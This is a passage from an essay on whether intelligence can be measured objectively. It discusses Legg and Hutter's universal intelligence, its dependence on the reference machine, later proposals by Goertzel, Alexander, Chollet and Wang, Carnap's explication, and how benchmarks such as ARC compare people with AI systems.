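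Some methods may still work better than others in practice. Wolpert presents the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that methods tie exactly when every problem in the set is equally likely and the set contains every problem that results from shuffling which option has which value. The sets of problems people want to solve are unlikely to meet this condition.

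Still, as Wolpert points out, a non-uniform world doesn't by itself favour any particular method. A method's expected performance is the sum, over all problems, of each problem's probability times how well the method does on it. The weighted totals for the human and the machine on three tasks use the same arithmetic, so here too different weights can reverse the order. The objective view therefore needs unequal weights that nobody chose to suit a purpose.

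### Building universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter thought the weights could be based on simplicity. They gave a short version of their measure in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and the full version in *Universal Intelligence* a year later. They expressed mathematically each part of their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

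An agent, written π, is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, written μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, but a cleverer player would keep a tally in case they were biased.

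An agent needs a goal, which the reward supplies. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude agents that don't understand language, such as dogs and most programs. Legg and Hutter therefore reward the right behaviour, as animal trainers do. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it.

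Legg and Hutter next needed a figure, V(π, μ), for how well an agent does in an environment. If they simply added up rewards, the result would depend on when they stopped counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. The usual solution is to shrink rewards by a fixed percentage for each turn of delay, but someone would have to pick the percentage. Legg and Hutter wanted "a single test of intelligence for machines, not a range of tests" that varied with a free parameter. So they admitted only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, and let V be the expected total. This removes the parameter, but how much patience is rewarded now depends on how each environment spreads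 its rewards over time.

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to include every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, which rules out equal weights even without the no-free-lunch theorem. They based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, which suggests that people regard a preference for simple patterns as part of intelligence.

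To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The program has to run on some particular computer, and the one they choose is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine, meaning an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8 and one of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent's universal intelligence is then

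Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

summed over all the environments.

Legg and Hutter didn't want luck to count as intelligence. They describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note after each yes, and the questioner keeps it after each no. Any sensible player will say yes to the thirteenth note, but the questioner then shoots them. A very unintelligent player might say no and survive. Yes was still the intelligent answer given the evidence, so the measure has to reward good use of evidence on average, over many environments.

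Other intelligence tests reflect a culture's or a species' view of which abilities are important. Legg and Hutter argued that computation seems to be a fundamental property rather than the product of any culture, so weights based on it should not favour any culture or species. They described universal intelligence as objective because it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". An agent's Υ, unlike a person's g, would also be the same if no other agent existed.

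They didn't claim to have a test, since no program can calculate K for every environment. They compared their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. On this view, it is better to define the ideal and keep improving the tests. Four years later Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test "is not straightforward".

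The weak point is the step from Occam's razor to the weights. An agent that bets on simplicity will tend to succeed if simple environments really are more common, but otherwise the measure rewards an unfounded bias toward simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter answer the no-free-lunch theorem by pointing out that it assumes uniform weights, and theirs are not uniform. They are right, but Wolpert replies to arguments of this kind that they escape the theorem by assuming a particular set of weights, and that this assumption still needs a defence.

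### A table-learner above Deep Blue

Deep Blue can only play chess, which has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this agent takes the action that has worked best so far, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can learn some regularity in almost any environment, including the simplest ones, which carry most of the weight.

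Some made-up numbers show how lopsided the sum can be. If chess took only 10 bits to describe, perfect play would add less than 0.001 to an agent's score. A learner that earned just a third of the possible reward in a 3-bit environment would add about 0.042. (A real description of chess would be much longer, and the gap far greater.)

The basic learner in turn ranks below agents with more memory or foresight. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The basic learner can't detect this pattern, but an agent that also records its previous action can. In another, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then get sixteen times as much for sliding down. Only an agent that looks two steps ahead will reliably climb. These rankings are sensible, but Legg and Hutter admit that for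 more complex agents it is usually hard to work out which scores higher.

By construction, no agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

It is unclear where people would rank. Legg and Hutter suppose that a person would do well in extremely simple environments. In others, they wonder whether people might score "not that high" compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. They leave the question to experiment. If people did score lower, anyone who held the objective view and accepted the formula would have to call those algorithms more intelligent than people, even if the algorithms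 did badly at everything people care about. Others would take the result as a reason to doubt the formula's weights.

### What the reference machine changes

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for playing chess would make chess a very simple environment. Kolmogorov complexity therefore depends on the reference machine. But any universal machine can run another's programs if it first loads a translator. If translators of c bits exist in both directions, no complexity differs by more than c bits between the two machines.

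A fixed difference of c bits hardly matters for many uses in mathematics, but in Υ it appears in an exponent, so it can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^c. That factor is about a thousand for ten bits and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Müller gives an extreme case in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Suppose a million coin tosses are recorded as a string of bits. An ordinary machine, fed random bits as its program, would print that exact string with a probability of about 1 in 2^1,000,000. The machine can be altered so that the one-bit program "0" prints the string, and every program that begins with "1" runs as it would have done before without the 1. Every other program is then only one bit longer, but the probability of the string is more than a half. Both machines are universal, and nothing in the theory makes one a better choice than the other.

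Legg and Hutter acknowledged in *Universal Intelligence* that the order of two agents can change with the reference machine, and called the protection against this partial. They expected the effect to be small for very capable agents, as long as the machines were simple. This is the most natural defence of the measure, and it works for agents that only have to predict a sequence. A bad choice of machine leads such an agent to make only a limited number of mistakes, because new evidence eventually corrects it. An agent that acts may not get that evidence, since it never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently. A single wrong move can also be irreversible.

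### Leike and Hutter's proofs

Eight years after *Universal Intelligence*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective". They used a slightly different version, in which scores lie between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less.

Their simplest proof needs only one environment. If AIXI's first move is a, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that starts with a, and 1 forever to any agent that starts with another move. A new reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and shares the other 0.01 among all environments in the old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so the machine is still universal. AIXI, which still plans using the old machine, now scores at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. Any agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.99, even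 if it ignores its surroundings from then on. The same construction works with any number less than 1 in place of 0.99.

For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Suppose a machine gives a weight of 0.05 to the old mixture of all environments and 0.5 to a new environment, which behaves just like the old mixture until the agent acts and then never gives any reward again. An agent that has so far done nothing will have seen the same things in either case, so the new environment remains ten times as likely as the old mixture. If the agent acts, it can expect at most 1/11 of the maximum reward, or about 0.09. The best agent by these weights will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it can expect more than 0.1 that way.

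Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the threat makes the agent follow whatever doctrine is built into the machine. By lowering the threshold, they can make the best agent follow the doctrine for as long as the rewards still matter. If the doctrine predicts only one bit in three correctly, so will AIXI, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

A third kind of machine makes all agents tie. If only an agent's first m steps count, a machine can begin each program with m random bits and use them to decide which of the agent's moves to flip. The agent's moves then make no difference to its reward when averaged over all possible bits.

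Comparing agents by dominance requires no weights, but it can't rank any of them if the list of environments includes every computable one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is then Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. Suppose a clever agent seemed to dominate a stupid one. At some point in some history, the two must act differently. There is a computable environment that replays that history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the stupid agent's move and 0 forever for any other. The stupid agent does better there, so the clever one does not dominate it. Dominance can therefore be useful only if someone has restricted the list.

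### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Their results don't show that two reasonable machines would produce different rankings of a person and a table-learner. But a defender of the objective view has to say what makes a machine reasonable without relying on what anybody wants from it.

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols that the reference machine may use. That would exclude Müller's altered machine, which has a million random bits built in. The convention is sensible, but there are other ways to measure a machine's size. Unlike a switch from metres to feet, which never changes which of two rods is longer, the choice of measure can change which of two agents ranks higher.

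Müller tried to weight machines by how easily other machines can imitate them. The altered machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the altered one. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general. Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine until it starts to imitate another machine, which in turn starts to imitate another, and so on. If the process settled down, the share of time it spent at each machine would be that machine's natural weight, regardless of the starting point.

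The process doesn't settle down. Müller proved this by constructing an endless chain of computers, each more likely than the last to imitate the next, so that the process can move down the chain and never return. He compares this to a computer virus that makes slightly modified copies of itself. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable weights, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller also argues that no other method could fully succeed, because one can always swap the names of the outputs, and nothing in the mathematics favours one naming over another. This argument is less conclusive than the proof about the chain, but it leaves the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that a natural machine exists.

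Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translations to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter worked out upper limits on the length of the translations for their own bad machines:

| Effect of the bad machine | Bits to run it on the standard machine | Bits to run the standard machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| All agents tie for m steps | Enough to describe the standard machine and m, plus a constant | m |
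| The best agent keeps to a policy while that promises more than ε | Enough to describe the standard machine, the policy and ε, plus a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

A limit on the length of translations between machines would rule out the machine that makes agents tie over a long life, because its translation could take a million bits for a million steps. The limit would help much less against the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, translating programs from the standard machine to the dogmatic one adds 7 bits, and translating them back adds little if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing. The machine that ruined AIXI's score also has a short translation, since it cut every other environment to a hundredth of its old weight, which corresponds to fewer than 7 bits. Leike and Hutter object more fundamentally that such a limit "just pushes the choice" back to the standard machine.

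Their remaining suggestion is to change the agent. AIXI goes wrong partly because it stops exploring too soon and so never discovers that the actions it avoids are safe. A variant, BayesExp, explores more. Over time, the average gap between the reward it gets and the most it could still get shrinks to zero, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it has good reason to think will be disastrous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where rewards are low and its actions make no difference, since it is then doing as well as it still can. Exploration wouldn't help in the environment where the first move settles everything. More importantly, this suggestion only guarantees how one agent will do in the long run, and doesn't supply the weights needed to rank agents.

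Υ looked like the best candidate for an objective measure of intelligence, but so far it ranks agents only relative to a machine that somebody picked. This does not refute the objective view, because somebody may still find a reason, independent of any use, to prefer one class of machines.

### A test that people could run

José Hernández-Orallo had been working on a practical test since the late 1990s. His C-test asked people to continue series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m, and measured the difficulty of each series with a computable version of Kolmogorov complexity. People's results agreed closely with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. Other researchers then found that fairly simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, so answering such questions could not be the whole of intelligence.

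Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to design a test for any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast, that an examiner could stop at any time and still get an approximate score. They first identified problems with basing such a test on Υ. By their estimate, about 16 of the simplest environments would carry some 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the rest, "where more interesting things might happen". A genius who was bad at trivial things would therefore do poorly. Scores on such tiny environments would also be unstable and depend heavily on the reference machine. Many of the simplest environments don't distinguish between agents, because they give the same reward whatever an agent does.

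To fix this, they proposed using only environments that distinguish between agents, respond immediately, and are balanced, so that an agent's expected score is not high or low merely because of how the environment gives rewards. Complex environments count for more than they do in Υ, and the test gets harder or easier to suit the subject. Rewards can be anything the subject values, such as a banana for an ape.

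These are improvements, and some are hard to dispute. An environment that gives every agent the same reward doesn't measure anything. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe still have to choose how fast the weights fall with complexity, how to count time, and which environments to sample. They object to another researcher's proposal to ignore all environments below some minimum complexity, because it isn't clear where to set the minimum and subjects of low ability need the simple ones. They say their test would measure general intelligence if the environments came from unbiased universal machines, so the earlier difficulty of finding such machines remains.

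### Dropping the machine, or dropping the goals

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that claims about the intelligence of software alone can't be objective, because what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it. He compares separating software from hardware to the old idea of a mind separate from its body. He instead describes the agent as part of its environment, with no interpreter in between, and treats intelligence as the ability to generalise from examples. On his account, the best rule to draw from examples is the weakest one that fits them, meaning the one that rules out the least, which is not necessarily the shortest.

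This removes the reference machine from the definition, which Legg and Hutter did not manage to do. But the theory still needs a vocabulary, the set of distinctions that a particular body can make in a particular place. Bennett's argument for weak rules assumes that all tasks expressible in that vocabulary are equally likely, and they may not be equally likely in another vocabulary. Bennett makes a good case that a body and its surroundings fix the vocabulary as a matter of fact. However, anyone comparing a person with a program in a data centre must still decide which tasks to include.

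*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, from 2026, defines a system's intelligence density without using rewards, as log N ÷ C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. A table of all the products of two single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, so its density is about 6.6 ÷ 700, or 0.01. The method taught at school needs the same table plus perhaps 100 bits of rules for carrying, and those 800 bits are enough to multiply numbers of any length. Its density for two n-digit numbers is about 6.6n ÷ 800, which grows without limit as n increases, while the density of a table shrinks towards zero as the table gets larger. The paper uses the word "knowing" only for systems whose density grows without limit.

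This measure and Υ treat memorisation differently. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results, so they would call such a machine intelligent if it could do well in enough environments. The 2026 definition would give it a density of practically zero. Both formulas are precise, and the disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" should cover.

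The density also fails to produce the ranking that the objective view needs. A single logic gate scores 0.25, while a brain with about 10¹⁴ bits in its synapses, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers on paper, would score less than a billionth of that. The paper doesn't conclude that the gate is more intelligent, and puts more weight on whether a system's density keeps growing. A chess engine, a language model and a human brain all meet that criterion. The score also depends on the level of description, since storing the same neural network at 16 bits per number instead of 32 would double it. Counting outputs also requires choosing a domain, such as arithmetic, language or chess. The paper accepts this on the grounds that "intelligence is always intelligence with respect to some domain".

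## Measures that name their purpose, from 2010

If a measure of intelligence depends on somebody's choice of tasks, one response is to make that choice an explicit part of the formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that wasn't limited to any particular set of senses, environments or goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought this was too ambitious. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), he looked for a definition that would avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and excessive anthropomorphism. People and practical AI systems are fairly general, but they specialise in the environments and goals they actually have. To reflect this, Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) offered two measures, "pragmatic general intelligence" and an "efficient" version of it.

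### Goertzel's two formulas

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, defines the pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π as

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T),

summed over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T. V is the reward the agent can expect if someone gives it goal g in environment μ for that interval. The weight of the environment is ν, and γ is the weight of the goal in that environment, so finding shelter can count for a lot in a storm and for nothing in a library. The remaining term, τ, is 1 if the interval is a sensible length of time for judging that goal and 0 if it isn't.

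Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments by their simplicity on a chosen machine, and each environment comes with its own rewards, so the user has no ν or γ to fill in. Goertzel's formula gives no result until somebody supplies both sets of weights. Two people who supply different weights will get different numbers for the same agent without contradicting each other.

The efficient version divides each expected reward by Q, the computing resources the agent used to earn it. If Q varies between attempts, the formula averages over its possible values. Suppose a courier firm tests two route-planning programs, giving single deliveries a weight of 0.7 and full-day schedules a weight of 0.3.

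| | Single deliveries | Full-day schedules | Pragmatic | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 0.9, using 10 units | 0.8, using 20 units | 0.87 | 0.075 |
| Planner B | 0.6, using 2 units | 0.3, using 5 units | 0.51 | 0.228 |

Planner A's efficient score is 0.7 × 0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ 20 = 0.075, about a third of planner B's. Planner A does better on both kinds of job, so it dominates planner B, and no positive weighting of the jobs could put B ahead. Dividing by effort puts B ahead because effort wasn't on the list of tasks.

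Dividing by resource use can also produce misleading rankings. A program that guesses routes almost at random might score 0.05 on each job and use only 0.1 units. Its efficient score would be 0.5, more than twice planner B's, but hardly anyone would call it the most intelligent of the three. Q is also a problem because it combines time, memory and energy in one number, so someone has to decide how much each counts. Goertzel mentions the alternative of keeping these resources separate and comparing agents on resources and goals together, which amounts to looking for dominance on a longer list.

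Goertzel also measures an agent's breadth by how evenly its efficient score is spread over different situations. Planner A gets 84% of its efficient score from single deliveries and planner B gets 92%, so A is broader. Goertzel regards all of these as measures of some aspect of intelligence, and doesn't think any number or list of numbers could capture the whole.

The courier firm can take its weights from its order book, but it is much less clear where weights for life in general would come from. The 2010 paper describes a way to estimate the quantities by observing a real system in its real environment, which is sensible for a single system. But a person and a program have different surroundings and goals, so their estimates would not rank them against each other unless someone first chose weights for both.

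### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares the intelligence of two agents without giving either a numerical score. The method treats each environment as a voter that votes for whichever agent earns more total reward there, or for a tie if they earn the same. The margin doesn't matter, since anyone could make an otherwise identical environment in which every reward was 10,000 times as large. This avoids a weakness of averages, which can rank agents differently when one task's scores are rescaled.

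The difficulty is how to count the votes. Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to elections with at least three options, which here are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". A fair rule should respect a unanimous preference, and its result for any two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two. With a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which one voter always decides. A single environment would be a poor dictator, because Alexander proves that, for any agent and any one environment, some other agent earns exactly the same reward there by repeating the first agent's moves and ignoring everything that happens.

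With infinitely many environments, other rules become possible. Each rule consists of a collection of winning blocs, which are groups of environments whose votes are enough to win. A winning bloc still wins if more environments join it, and the environments that two winning blocs share also form a winning bloc. If all the environments split into two groups, exactly one group wins. Mathematicians call a collection that meets these conditions an ultrafilter. The conditions keep the ranking consistent. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc, and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C wherever the two overlap, which is also a winning bloc.

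Alexander calls a list of environments together with such a rule an electorate. Suppose that agent A does better in every even-numbered environment on the list and agent B in every odd-numbered one. One of these two groups must be a winning bloc, but it can be either, so A is more intelligent according to some electorates and B according to others. If A does better in all but a finite number of the environments, every electorate without a dictator ranks A higher. This condition is a little less strict than dominance because it allows some exceptions, but the ranking of many pairs still depends on the electorate.

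Alexander isn't troubled by these disagreements and suggests that different electorates may measure different types of intelligence. He also concludes more generally that a definition that can't avoid arbitrary choices should leave them open as parameters. Attitude to risk is one of these choices. One agent might stop playing as soon as it has earned a point, while another plays on, sometimes winning far more and sometimes losing everything. Which is more intelligent depends on how much the user minds a loss.

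Nobody can hold one of these elections, because logicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist but that nobody can exhibit a specific one. Alexander says the comparisons are purely theoretical and warns that it "could potentially be dangerous" to apply them to human beings. He intended them for judging a general-purpose AI on "well-defined, rational, emotionless tasks". They take account of emotions, knowledge and understanding only as far as these help an agent collect rewards. They also treat every agent as a fixed rule, whereas a human chess player improves from one game to the next. Alexander thus states the purpose of his definition, and that purpose does not include ranking people against one another or against machines.

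### Chollet's measure of learning

In the same year, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition centred on improvement with practice. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", relative to a scope, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark Chollet designed, quotes the definition on its website. The scope is the set of tasks that count. Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the practice or data it gets afterwards. Generalisation difficulty is how far the new tasks differ from those it has already seen. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one is the one that becomes more skilful at unfamiliar tasks.

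The definition makes these allowances because developers can build skill into a system, as the makers of Deep Blue did with chess, or train it on millions of examples. Skill gained in either way is not evidence that the system could learn something else.

In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2022) makes the same distinction, writing S(t) for a system's score at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which the score is rising. Suppose two programs both score 80. One was built to score 80 and never changes, while the other started at 20 and has gained 60 points in ten hours. They have the same skill, but the first has a learning rate of 0 and the second 6 points an hour. Wang thinks the rate is closer to what people mean by "intelligence", and that S(t) is better called skill or expertise. People who know more have usually learned faster,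 because people start from roughly similar positions. Computers start from different positions, so nobody can work out a program's learning rate from its present score alone.

Someone still has to choose which tasks a measure covers, and Chollet chose tasks that people can do. He argued that it makes no sense to speak of intelligence over all possible tasks, because by the no-free-lunch theorem no system beats any other on all of them. Human intelligence isn't universal either. People are good at finding a short route through a set of dots by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining dot. To make comparisons between people and machines fair, Chollet designed his benchmark, ARC, to rely on only a small amount of knowledge, as close as possible to what people are born with.

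Wang agrees about learning but not about this scope. He objects that ARC is all about vision, and he thinks it would be "totally pointless" to test a robot on human problems if its sensors and limbs were nothing like a person's. The two researchers want the measure for different purposes. Human tasks are a reasonable scope for testing whether a machine could learn the range of things that people learn, but not for a theory of intelligence that covers every kind of system.

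Chollet's definition is also hard to apply to people and machines together. Comparing their efficiency requires a common unit for a person's childhood and a language model's training text, and no unit is obviously right. The definition may also be too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it.

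### Choosing a definition for its usefulness

Goertzel, Alexander and Chollet offer three different definitions of intelligence, so we need a way to choose between them. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem in 1950 with the word "probability". He proposed a procedure called explication, which transforms "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Carnap thought we should ask whether the new concept is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals, and that it makes little sense to ask whether it is the right one.

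Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. By "fruitful" he meant useful for stating general laws. His example was the word "fish", which once included whales and dolphins. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could say more that was true of every animal in the narrower group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity matters only once the other requirements are satisfied.

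*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) applies the four requirements to intelligence. Some researchers define an intelligent machine as one that works like a brain. Wang finds this too close to the human case, because wanting to fly isn't the same as wanting to fly like a bird. Others define it as one that solves hard problems, but they can't say why some problems require intelligence and others don't. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, but it needs unlimited computing power, so by Wang's definition it is arguably not intelligent.

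Wang admits that the requirements conflict, so each researcher chooses a definition by a weighted sum, with weights decided subjectively. He still insists that the definitions are "not equally good". The two claims are compatible, because a definition that does worse than another on all four requirements will lose under any weights, just as a dominated system does. When each of two definitions is better in some respect, people who want different things from a definition can reasonably choose differently.

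*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses Wang's four requirements to compare six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting well. Chen wants to compare people and AI systems fairly, so a definition's fruitfulness depends partly on whether researchers can afford to test it. It also depends on what Chen calls reflection: a system that does better than another on the test should be likely to do better in similar real-world situations. IQ scores fail this condition because developers can train a program for each part of an IQ test and get a high score that predicts little about its performance elsewhere. Chen chooses an extended version of the sixth definition, which treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

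Chen's paper is better evidence that the debate about how intelligent AI systems are will continue than that it "can finally come to an end", as Chen hopes. Wang wanted a goal for people who build AI, Chen wanted a way to compare AI with people, and they reached different definitions from the same four requirements, as we would expect if the pragmatic view is right.

But someone who holds the objective view can also accept Carnap's method of explication. Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical rather than practical purposes. The zoologists' concept of fish was useful to them because it followed a real difference between animals that existed before anybody needed it. A defender of the objective view can expect the most fruitful concept of intelligence to follow a real difference too.

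### Intelligence and usefulness

An obvious objection to the pragmatic view is that it confuses intelligence with usefulness. A program that sorts a list of names is very useful, but few people would call it intelligent. Wang raises this objection to defining intelligence by the problems a system can solve. If every problem counts, AI is just another name for computing. Counting only problems that the human mind alone can solve leads to the AI effect, in which the list gets shorter each time a machine solves one.

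The reply is that a use can be the reason for measuring something without being what is measured. A doctor finds a thermometer useful, but it measures the patient's temperature. Similarly, an employer might have a practical reason to want to know how quickly a candidate would pick up an unfamiliar job, but would need a measure of learning to find out.

The pragmatic view needs a way to tell which useful measures are measures of intelligence, and Carnap's requirement of similarity supplies one. Chen's example is defining intelligence by the time it takes to run 100 metres, which would be simple and exact but has nothing to do with what anyone means by the word. Similarity rules out clear cases like this, but it doesn't single out one measure, because ordinary usage is divided. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, argues that success at tasks should count slightly more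 than Wang allows, which would fit how people talk about animals and human experts.

### Explaining success on new tasks

The pragmatic view has more trouble with explanations that cite intelligence. Suppose a system does well at a task that nobody prepared it for. On the objective view, it may have succeeded because it is intelligent, meaning that the capacity that produced its earlier successes also produced this one. If its intelligence is only a weighted sum of scores, calling it intelligent doesn't explain the new success, because a sum of past scores doesn't cause later ones.

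People who hold the pragmatic view can explain a system's performance by how it works. Deep Blue's method explains both its win at chess and its inability to do anything else. Calling it intelligent or unintelligent would explain nothing more. The weighted sum is still useful for predicting performance on a new task, provided that the tasks in it resemble the new one.

This answer works as long as different successes have different causes. Wang's learning rate is a test case because he believes it comes mainly from how a system is designed and only a little from what it has been taught. If one such ability explained success at new tasks of every kind, in both people and machines, we would have good reason to call it intelligence, whatever our purposes. The evidence so far doesn't show that one does. Even for different versions of his own AI system, Wang expects only a partial order, with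 some pairs unranked because the result depends on the task and the environment. Carnap noticed that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test and later dropped it because they found no laws connecting the scores with anything else. A measure of general learning ability would need such laws too, and until they are found, the pragmatic view loses very little by doing without it.

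### Whoever picks the use

The remaining worry is that whoever picks the use can pick the winner. In the courier firm's case, the maker of planner A will advertise the pragmatic score and the maker of planner B the efficient score, and both figures are correct. The choice of competitors matters too. Wang suggests ranking each system by the percentage of other systems it beats. A system that beats 80 out of 100 others would have a rank of 80. If researchers then added another 100 systems, all weaker, its rank would rise to 90 although it hadn't changed. Wang concedes that such a figure has only temporary value.

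However, choosing the use only settles which question to ask. If the courier firm decides what it needs before it sees any scores, neither maker can choose the winner. Published results can also show which weightings change the order. In the earlier three-task example, the human beats the machine only if task A counts more than twice as much as task C. Readers who know this can tell which one ranks higher for their own purpose. A formula that names no purpose doesn't solve the problem either. For example, somebody still has to choose the reference machine for universal intelligence, and most readers would never notice that choice.

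These precautions fail when the stated purpose is vague. "Being generally useful" does not determine how much task A matters compared with task C, so someone can use it to justify either order, and a company that publishes its own comparison can choose the order that suits it.

### Octane ratings

People who hold the pragmatic view also have to show that a ranking can depend on a purpose and still be a matter of fact. Octane rating, for example, measures how well petrol resists knocking, which happens when part of the fuel in an engine ignites at the wrong moment. Engineers run the fuel in a standard test engine and compare it with mixtures of isooctane and heptane. A fuel rated 95 knocks as much as a mixture of 95% isooctane and 5% heptane. The scale exists only because people build engines that knock, but a fuel's rating doesn't depend on what anyone wants it to be.

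The octane rating depends on the purpose in more than one way. One of the two standard tests runs the engine hotter and faster than the other. Pure ethanol scores about 109 on the milder test and about 90 on the harsher one, while isooctane scores 100 on both by definition, so which fuel ranks higher depends on the test. A diesel engine needs fuel that ignites easily under pressure, so petrol with a high octane rating would be a bad choice for it. These results are all facts, but they don't establish which fuel is best for engines in general.

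So a measure can be relative to a purpose and still be factual, as long as the purpose is definite enough to fix the test. Octane ratings easily meet this condition because engineers agree on what knocking is and how to run the test engine. The courier firm's ranking of its planners can meet it too. Calling a machine "more intelligent than a person" without naming a purpose does not.

Someone who holds the objective view could reply that some other properties of fuels don't depend on a purpose. A litre of diesel releases more heat than a litre of petrol, whatever the engine or the reason for burning it. The octane example shows that a ranking of intelligence could be factual and still depend on a purpose, but it doesn't show that intelligence is more like an octane rating than like heat.

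## How people and AI systems are scored against each other, from 2019

A claim that an AI system is "above human level" depends on how evaluators choose the tasks, the people who provide the human baseline, the tools each side may use, the rule that turns answers into scores, the weight of each task and the threshold for success. In results from 2025 and 2026, several of these choices changed which side came out ahead.

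### Tasks

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize launched the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

These games aren't a neutral sample of what people can do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC tasks as hard for AI systems and easy for humans, and the organisation makes new versions as AI catches up. This is a sensible way to find out what machines still lack, but it gives people a head start almost by design. The lead may not last long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score in the yearly competition on the second version rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

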